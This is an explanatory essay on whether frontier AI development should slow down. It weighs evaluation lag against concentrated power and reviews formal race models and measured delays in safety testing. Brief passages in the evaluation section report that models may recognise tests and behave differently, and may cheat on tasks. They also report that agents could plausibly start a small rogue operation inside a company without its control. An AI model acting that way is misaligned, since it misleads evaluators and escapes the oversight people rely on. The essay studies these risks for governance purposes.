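# Racing ahead or slowing down in AI development: late safety testing against concentrated power

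## The two risks and why they can pull against each other

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Frontier developers raise two worries. One is that they may move so fast that nobody finds out in time whether a system is safe. The other is that a few of them, perhaps backed by governments, may come to hold capabilities that nobody else has. Slowing down is the obvious remedy for the first worry, but a common objection is that it makes the second worse. How far this objection holds depends on which work slows down, who slows down, and what they keep for themselves in the meantime.

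### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error on text it has not seen before. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every piece correctly with complete certainty would score zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

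In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful and honest assistant. Pretraining loss measures none of this, which is a large omission. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training.

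Evaluation means testing what a system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without a model's help, and evaluators measure how much the help raises their success. Some developers have published safety frameworks in which they name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without sufficient safeguards, and explain how test results affect whether they continue development or release a model.

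A developer can run these tests just before release, but by then its own staff may have been using the model for some time. This internal deployment has become a large part of how the companies work. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in early September 2026, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Tests before release come too late to catch a problem in that loop. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's chief executive wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, to examine training pipelines as well as finished models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

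The developer releases the model last. Usually it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. If the model is open-weight, the developer instead publishes the parameters, which anyone can download and run.

### Evaluation lag and power concentration

Evaluation lag is the delay between when a system exists or is used and when evaluators know enough about its risks. OpenAI supplied an example in November 2026, when it published a chart of its models' pretraining loss with one point for an unreleased internal model. Two days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability report that drew on tests of public models. Readers of both documents could learn how well the internal model predicted text, but they could not learn from METR's report what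 it was able to do.

Besides secrecy, testing lags because models outgrow the tests. For years, a low score on a hard test gave a rough upper limit on what a model could do, and developers built new tests to show that their models had not reached dangerous thresholds. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models were saturating METR's suite for measuring time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Once a model passes nearly everything in a suite, evaluators learn only that its limit is higher than the suite can measure.

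Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states gain economic, political or military power that others cannot check. A small, real example is a company that has a strong hacking model and does not release it. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, starting with Anthropic's Mythos models, which broke new ground in computer security, for attack as well as defence. Holding such a model back may well be prudent, but it also lets one company decide who may use it to look for weaknesses in everybody else's software. How serious that is depends on whether courts, governments, customers or rivals can see and limit what the company does with the model.

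### What "slowing down" can mean

People who agree that AI development should slow down may want different things. They may want developers to train new models less often or with less computing power (compute), or to use AI less in AI research. Or they may only want developers to release finished models to the public later (a release delay).

| What slows | What can carry on | What evaluators gain |
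|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | Use and sale of existing models; safety research | Fewer new systems to assess in a given year |
| Internal use of AI for AI research | Research led by people; training runs; releases | A research process that people can still follow |
| Release | Training and internal use | Time with a finished model before the public has it, if the developer lets them in |

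One example of slower development is OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The White House plan that Siegler describes would instead delay release. Officials would vet frontier models before wide release, but the plan by itself would not slow work inside the company. Less use of AI in research is the hardest of these for an outsider to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking it by publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the compute goes.

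"Pacing", the word most of the companies now use, covers any deliberate slowing of how fast capabilities advance, and it doesn't have to mean stopping. Amodei asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have, but he excludes a halt to training.

It also matters whom a slowdown binds. One firm can act alone, as OpenAI did with Astra. The leading firms can act together, which Amodei proposes for companies in democratic countries, though he adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Or a slowdown can bind everyone, including authoritarian states. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had this broadest kind in mind when they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary technical and governance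 tools. As a slowdown binds more developers, fewer are left outside it to gain ground, but the parties trust each other less and compliance becomes harder to check.

### Lead time and capability gap

How much ground an outsider can gain depends on how far behind it starts, which can be measured in two ways. Lead time is the number of calendar months one developer is ahead of another. If a rival today matches what the leader had in June, the lead time is the number of months since June. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers' systems, measured in months of progress at an ordinary pace. The two measures agree while progress is steady but differ when it speeds up.

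Anthropic's models from early 2026 provide an example. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many tests into a single scale, and Anthropic computed its own version, partly from internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, about 161. At the earlier trend of about 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken some six months. The essay's title gives a higher figure because it is based on the fitted trend lines. The slope after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times the slope before, so two months at the new rate equal more than eight at the old one. A rival that matched Opus 4.6 on the day Mythos Preview appeared would have been two months behind in time, but six to eight months behind in capability at the earlier rate of progress.

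Pretraining loss shows a sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On that measure, a three-month lead now equals about 21 months of progress at the old rate.

The factor of seven probably overstates the change in what models can do, because much of the earlier progress came after pretraining and never appeared in the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend in the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text to measure on. Other measures show a smaller change. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared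 trends on four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, with models that reason at length before answering improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Those three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. On the fourth, which allows a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. A month of lead therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of progress, and anyone who says that a developer can safely wait three months has to specify whether they mean three months of lead or three months of progress.

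### The dilemma, and where it gives way

Suppose that evaluators need four months to understand each new system well enough to vouch for it. If the developers willing to wait are six months ahead of the nearest one that is not, they can wait and still be in the lead. If they are only three months ahead, they must either use the system before evaluators can vouch for it or lose the lead to a developer that is unwilling to wait. They face the same choice with a six-month lead if they have to wait again for the next model and have not rebuilt the lead in between. Amodei accepts a similar limit, which is that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

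Recursive self-improvement makes it harder to reduce both risks at once. As AI research speeds up, a developer gives up more capability with each month it waits, but safety tests still take calendar time and may take longer as older tests stop being useful. Faster research also increases the advantage a developer gains by not waiting when others do.

An agreement among all the leading developers would remove the pressure to skip tests, but it could concentrate power in another way. A handful of companies would hold the most capable systems between them, with official approval, and a rule strict enough to hold them back could also keep newcomers out. If these companies kept using their unreleased models internally, their lead over everyone else would grow with every month of delay. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge against Amodei's essay on the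 day it appeared. In this strong form, the dilemma leaves no safe speed, because fast development outpaces testing and slow development concentrates power in either the careful few or a careless developer that overtakes them.

However, a race can also concentrate power, contrary to the strong form's assumption that speed keeps it spread out. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the first developer to reach that stage may gain a growing lead over the others. A race gives every developer a reason to get there first and to keep its best models for its own researchers.

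Some slowdowns could reduce both risks. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, which would make it very hard to evade. They prefer a narrower rule that lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety research and on serving outside users, because "external access spreads power and information about model capabilities". Under such a rule, new systems would arrive more slowly, evaluators would have more time to test each one, and the public could keep using the current ones. The rule works only if companies cannot disguise capability research as other work. Westover and Sheffield expect them to try, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than fail to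 count real capability research.

Openness is a harder case because publishing what happens inside a developer shortens the evaluation lag for outsiders and weakens the developer's monopoly on know-how, but can also help rivals go faster. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim equally serves the public's interest in a slower race and the company's interest in keeping its lead, and outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which weighed more.

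### Chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies issued the statement *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 6 September 2026: Constantin reported Pachocki's call for an industry-wide slowdown.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, by the count in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
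- 22 November 2026: Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss and proposed it as a shared measure of pace; Altman backed the essay, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported.
- 24 November 2026: Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their reading of OpenAI's figures.
- By 2 December 2026: Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, the subject of Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
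- 4 December 2026: Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and an account of the measure's advantages and drawbacks.

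## What formal models of AI races show

The dilemma rests on guesses about behaviour, for example that a developer with a comfortable lead will use it for safety, or that a follower will press on regardless. Economists and safety researchers have modelled such guesses as games, in which each player picks the action that serves it best given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The games are crude, but they let us trace a conclusion back to the assumption that produced it, and fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse some conclusions that sound like common sense.

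### A race between two teams

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

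Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's system works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and it can then expect almost s − Δ.

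The follower does better by undercutting the leader's safety level s if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. The follower keeps its own safety low enough that the leader would lose the race if it were any more careful.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it gains nothing from undercutting. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.8 and the probability of disaster drops to 0.2. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the probability is zero.

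In this model, a larger lead reduces the risk of disaster. This formally supports the idea behind Amodei's limit on pacing, that companies in democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. Enmity increases the risk. With the same lead of 0.2, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.8. Teams that dread a rival's victory take more risks to prevent it, so in this model the fear of concentrated power is itself a cause of accidents.

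### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. When n teams all know each other's capabilities, the best team leads the second-best by μ/(n + 1) on average. As long as μ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). This probability rises with each additional team because the second-best team tends to be closer to the best.

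They also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e = 0.5 and μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team gains only a small extra chance of winning by cutting precautions, and it bears the added risk even when it would have won anyway. According to the paper's abstract, the danger rises with every increase in what teams know, but the table only partly supports this. At this moderate level of enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are somewhat safer than teams that know only their own. At e = 1 and μ = 2, they are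 less safe, and the risk of disaster is 42 per cent for two fully informed teams and 33 per cent for two that know only their own capability. On this model, publishing capability measurements, as METR does and Pachocki proposes, could help or harm. However, the teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they see a rival do, and being able to respond is most of the reason for watching a rival.

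Armstrong and colleagues give less equivocal advice on the number of teams. They think the most helpful way to reduce it is to encourage groups to merge. A single team would have no reason to skimp on safety, so by this logic the ideal number of developers is one. Nothing in the model counts against that, because it leaves out any harm that concentrated power might do to people outside the race. It includes a loser's enmity only as an influence on how the loser behaves.

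### Putting a price on the lead

The following illustration, which is not in the paper, adds such a price. Let H be the harm from a disaster and κ the harm that each unit of lead does by giving the leader power that others cannot check. For leads up to e, the expected loss is

H(1 − Δ/e) + κΔ

Each extra unit of lead reduces the first term by H/e and increases the second by κ, so a larger lead helps only while H/e exceeds κ.

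Let H = 10 and e = 0.5, so that H/e = 20. If κ = 5, a lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 6 + 1 = 7 and a lead of 0.4 gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the longer lead is better. If κ = 30, the same leads give 6 + 6 = 12 and 2 + 12 = 14, so the longer lead is worse. Once the lead exceeds e, the leader is completely safe, and extending the lead only increases the harm from concentrated power.

Enmity matters again because it lowers H/e. With κ = 15, a lead is worth having at e = 0.5 but not at e = 1, where each unit of lead provides half as much safety.

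Because the formula is linear in Δ, the best lead is either zero or the maximum. But perhaps only a system that works gives its owner power, in which case the second term should be κΔ multiplied by Δ/e, the probability that the system works. The best lead is then H/(2κ), up to a maximum of e. For κ = 30 that is one sixth, a modest lead rather than none. Nobody has measured κ, and much of the disagreement over whether a careful developer should try to get far ahead is about how large κ is compared with H.

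### Leads that make a race more dangerous

In the two-team game the follower always loses, so it never has a chance to gamble. It can gamble in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper marked as preliminary. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in steps, from knowledge level 1 to level 3, where they have mastered it and can use it without risk. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, from level 2 on, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

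Whether a gap is safer than a tie depends on how the follower behaves. In one numerical example, a state that deploys everything it knows runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster on each attempt. Once it has moved up a level, it can deploy something equally capable at a risk of 1 per cent. If enmity is high and the cruder technology has a decent chance of winning, the follower takes the higher risk while it is behind and becomes careful once it has caught up, so the gap is more dangerous than the tie. If enmity is moderate, or the cruder technology is too poor to win, the follower waits, and the danger comes when it draws level and both sides start deploying.

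This suggests that in AI, a lead of a few months over a hostile and capable rival may be particularly bad, because it is too large for the rival to feel secure and too small for it to give up. In the two-team game, by contrast, every increase in the lead up to e makes the world safer. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a follower can win with a worse system. Such a win seems plausible with a cyberweapon, but less so with a system whose whole advantage is faster research.

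In the same model, a safety advance can make a disaster more likely. With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy everything they know if the risk of doing so is below about 17 per cent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 per cent the follower holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. An advance that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race, because both states would start deploying everything they know. Further advances would reduce that chance.

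Rivals might also bargain over the gap between them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact could reduce both the pressure to cut corners on safety and the leader's monopoly on knowledge. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is moderate.

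### How a gap grows or closes

All of these models take the lead as given at some moment. To follow it over time, it helps to treat capability as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do, as a starting level plus all the speed a developer has put in since. Subtracting the follower's capability from the leader's gives the gap G at time t:

G(t) = G(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (v_L − v_F) ds

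Here v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leader and the follower, with 1 as the ordinary pace, and G is the capability gap in months of ordinary progress. If the speeds are constant, the gap at time t is G(0) + (v_L − v_F)t.

Suppose the leader starts three months ahead. If it halves its speed while the follower continues at the ordinary pace, the gap shrinks by half a month each month and closes after six months. If both halve their speed, the capability gap stays the same, but the lead time doubles to six months because the follower takes twice as long to reach the leader's present level.

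Recursive self-improvement has the opposite effect. If the leader's speed jumps to 4 and the follower's stays at 1, the gap after six months is 3 + 18 = 21. Even if the follower makes the same jump three months later, the gap grows to 12 by then and stays there, although the lead time is still three months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, makes the same point about a one-year lead, which could turn into many effective years.

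The formula takes each developer's speed as given and doesn't explain why one is faster than another. The speeds may depend on the gap, since followers can copy leaders and leaders can use their best models for research. A later section covers how large real gaps are.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms agree to advance only as fast as safety work does, at a speed g, where full speed is 1. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag L, when a model is deployed. A firm that secretly develops at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can notice. With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then races at full speed. Delaying release therefore makes cheating on an agreement to slow down more tempting if nobody outside the company can see what it has. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the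 lag with embedded evaluators.

This argument for openness is better than the two-team game's argument against it, because here the firms can react to what they learn. But this version of the model assumes that an AI system does no harm until its owner deploys it publicly, so it leaves out the dangers of internal deployment.

### When rivals hold back without a treaty

Fudenberg and Koh mainly ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down voluntarily. In their game, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

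If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a hazard smaller than that is not enough to make them slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's advance hurts it either way. Only a hazard above (1 − g)α can end a race that is already under way. Between the two values, racing and keeping to the threshold are both stable, and which one happens depends on the firms' expectations.

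For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two figures are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead considers waiting for its rival to catch up. Waiting is worthwhile if the firm expects both to show restraint afterwards. If it expects the rival to race regardless, waiting earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, while racing at once earns 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. Both firms would prefer joint restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

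Faster safety research lowers both figures and so makes restraint easier, because it raises the level firms can safely reach. In the contest between states, a small safety advance can have the opposite effect by making reckless action less risky.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every competitor, whoever causes it, and the size of that harm cancels out of the conditions that determine when a firm moves. Intuitively, a firm deciding whether to be first or second will suffer the catastrophe in either position, so its size cannot affect the choice. If that is right, convincing developers of the danger will not slow them down. The paper differs from Fudenberg and Koh on which alternatives a firm believes it has. If somebody is bound to go ahead, only the order in which firms move matters, but the size of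 the danger matters a great deal if restraint by one firm can lead to restraint by all.

In a third game, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), two countries that fear both a disaster and each other's dominance choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Racing cuts the probability of a safe outcome to 0.85. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When both pause, the frontrunner still wins with a probability P that rises with its lead, so the moratorium is worth 1 − PW to the country behind. If a disaster is worth 0, that country has no reason to break the moratorium as long as PW is below 0.15. With P at 0.73, W can be at most about 0.2. A bigger lead or a larger winner's advantage makes it harder to keep the country behind from racing, so a moratorium is easier to keep if the parties can also limit what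 the winner gets.

### How many laboratories, and how much they share

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. In the model, several laboratories choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard for a laboratory to accept the delay.

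The answer is 0.25 per cent, the monthly discount rate, under a rule that binds all three laboratories, and 8.3 per cent for a laboratory in a race. Of that 8.3 per cent, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the laboratory counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 from the commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives early. Racing laboratories get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and reduces the probability to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory restrains itself, it achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

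The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the contest until the laboratories raced at that speed. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, a racing laboratory demands only 1.7 per cent for a month's delay, and the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

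Adding competitors has the same effect here as it does when the two-team game is extended to more teams. With two, three and four laboratories, the required reduction in hazard is 5.0, 8.3 and 10.6 per cent, and the share of compute that goes to research is 11, 50 and 95 per cent (the model's maximum). These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

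So both models support having fewer developers, but neither includes the effects on everyone else. Gan's joint calculation leaves the prize out of the comparison because some laboratory always wins it. This assumes that which laboratory wins makes no difference to the world.

Gan also finds a way to slow the race that doesn't depend on having few developers. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research because its work would advance the shared frontier. In the model, laboratories then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This is the only result here in which spreading know-how goes together with slowing down. It requires complete and immediate publication, because any delay gives a laboratory a head start of the same length, and private research brings back the incentive to race. Gan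 also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same papers.

### How long to wait

Other models leave out competition and calculate how fast a sensible planner would adopt the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology with faster growth and an unknown chance of turning out harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Waiting has value because time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In their example, people start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8 per cent.

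The planner adopts the technology first where it could do least damage and holds back elsewhere. If half of the affected sectors cannot reverse adoption, and damage is between one and five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because, if its long-run benefits are enormous, a short delay forgoes only a small share of them. Private firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

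Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. If evaluators learn mostly from systems in use, they learn less during a delay, which weakens the case for waiting. The planner in their model controls the technology's adoption but not its invention, so the closest real-world equivalent is delaying a release. Nobody in the model gains from holding an unreleased technology, whereas an AI company gains when its own researchers use one.

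In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) arrives at much shorter delays by instead counting the remaining years of life of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because ageing would no longer kill them. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

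That compares launching now with never launching. If safety work lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better still, though about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. Leaving out discounting and the quality of life, it is worth waiting roughly as long as the yearly fall in risk, divided by the probability that a launch succeeds, exceeds 1/40. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent:

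- If it falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, waiting isn't worth the deaths, and the best time to launch is now.
- If it falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is just under 20 per cent.
- If it halves every year, about four years are enough.

In his fuller calculations, Bostrom also finds that the longest waits occur when safety progress is moderate. He then assumes that safety work goes fastest in the weeks and months after a highly capable system first exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

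In one extension, Bostrom adds safety tests that take place each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a disaster probability of r fails each test with probability r. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. The value of the tests depends on whether those in charge will let the results change their decision, and competition makes this less likely.

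The gap between decades and months comes largely from what each model counts. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner loses some output by waiting and can suffer permanent damage. Bostrom's model counts the lives lost by waiting and gives no weight to future generations who would never exist after an extinction. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would matter for deciding which timeline is best overall. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could concentrate power, such as a national security exemption that moves AI work into the military, or a strong control apparatus built to enforce the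 pause, but his calculations include none of them.

### What the models cannot show

These models cannot give the probability of a catastrophe or the right length of a pause, because the modeller has to assume the most important quantities. Gan's calibration fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, because no prize, however decisive, would then make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is possible when the hazard is above a certain level, but nobody can observe that hazard, and two developers who disagree about it may be playing different games.

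The models are also poor guides to concentrated power. They include it only as a loss to the competitors, represented by enmity in the contests between teams and between states, W in the moratorium game, and lost profit in the model of two firms. Customers, citizens and countries outside the race have no payoff. Such games can show that fewer developers would take fewer risks, but whether the public would be better off with three cautious companies than with ten reckless ones depends on what those three could do to the public with their power.

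Most of these models also assume that the players know how dangerous their own systems are. Bostrom's tests and Acemoglu and Lensman's quiet years are the exceptions. In the two-team game, the leader picks s directly. A real developer picks how much testing and safety work to do, and learns s only afterwards, if at all. A leader with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4 would aim for s = 0.8. If its tests miss half of what they should find and s is actually 0.4, the risk is 60 per cent, the same as with a leader only half as far ahead.

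## How far evaluation trails development: measurements and incidents

Developers have to test their systems to find out how dangerous they are, and three problems can delay or distort the answer. Testing takes time, and development continues meanwhile. Models become too capable for existing tests to measure. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a timely result can be misleading. Slower development would almost automatically leave more time for testing, but it would do much less about models that recognise tests.

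### How long testing takes

METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust that software using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to check any run in which the model may have cheated.

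The public often waits longer for results. METR posted its result for Claude Opus 4.6 15 days after Anthropic released the model, and for an early version of Mythos Preview 31 days after release. Early access shortens the wait. METR published its figure for GPT-5 in August 2025, the week OpenAI released the model, because OpenAI had let METR test it beforehand. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

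Those delays are measured from the release date, and internal deployment can start well before that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic has its own review process before internal deployment, but independent reviews took months. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November.

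METR also ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents could start running inside a company without its control. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but could not make it very robust. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and METR published the results on 19 May, so they described agents from at least two months earlier.

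### What changes in the meantime

The faster models improve, the more such a delay matters. METR (2026) calculated in January that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months and attributes it to METR's original plot. METR's own figure for that plot was seven months, so four months probably describes only the recent part of the trend. Kinniment and colleagues found in their update of 20 November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

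If the time horizon doubles every D months, then during an evaluation of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months (D = 4), it grows 1.41-fold during a two-month evaluation (T = 2). At half that pace (D = 8), it grows 1.19-fold. Growth depends only on the ratio of T to D, so if the doubling time were 3.6 months, a 1.8-month evaluation would give the same two factors at full and half pace. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would grow 1.22-fold during a two-month evaluation.

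The table applies the four-month figure to the delays above.

| Assessment | Delay counted from | Days to publication | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | Release | 15 | 1.09-fold |
| METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview | Release | 31 | 1.19-fold |
| METR's pilot at four companies | End of the assessment period | 64 | 1.44-fold |
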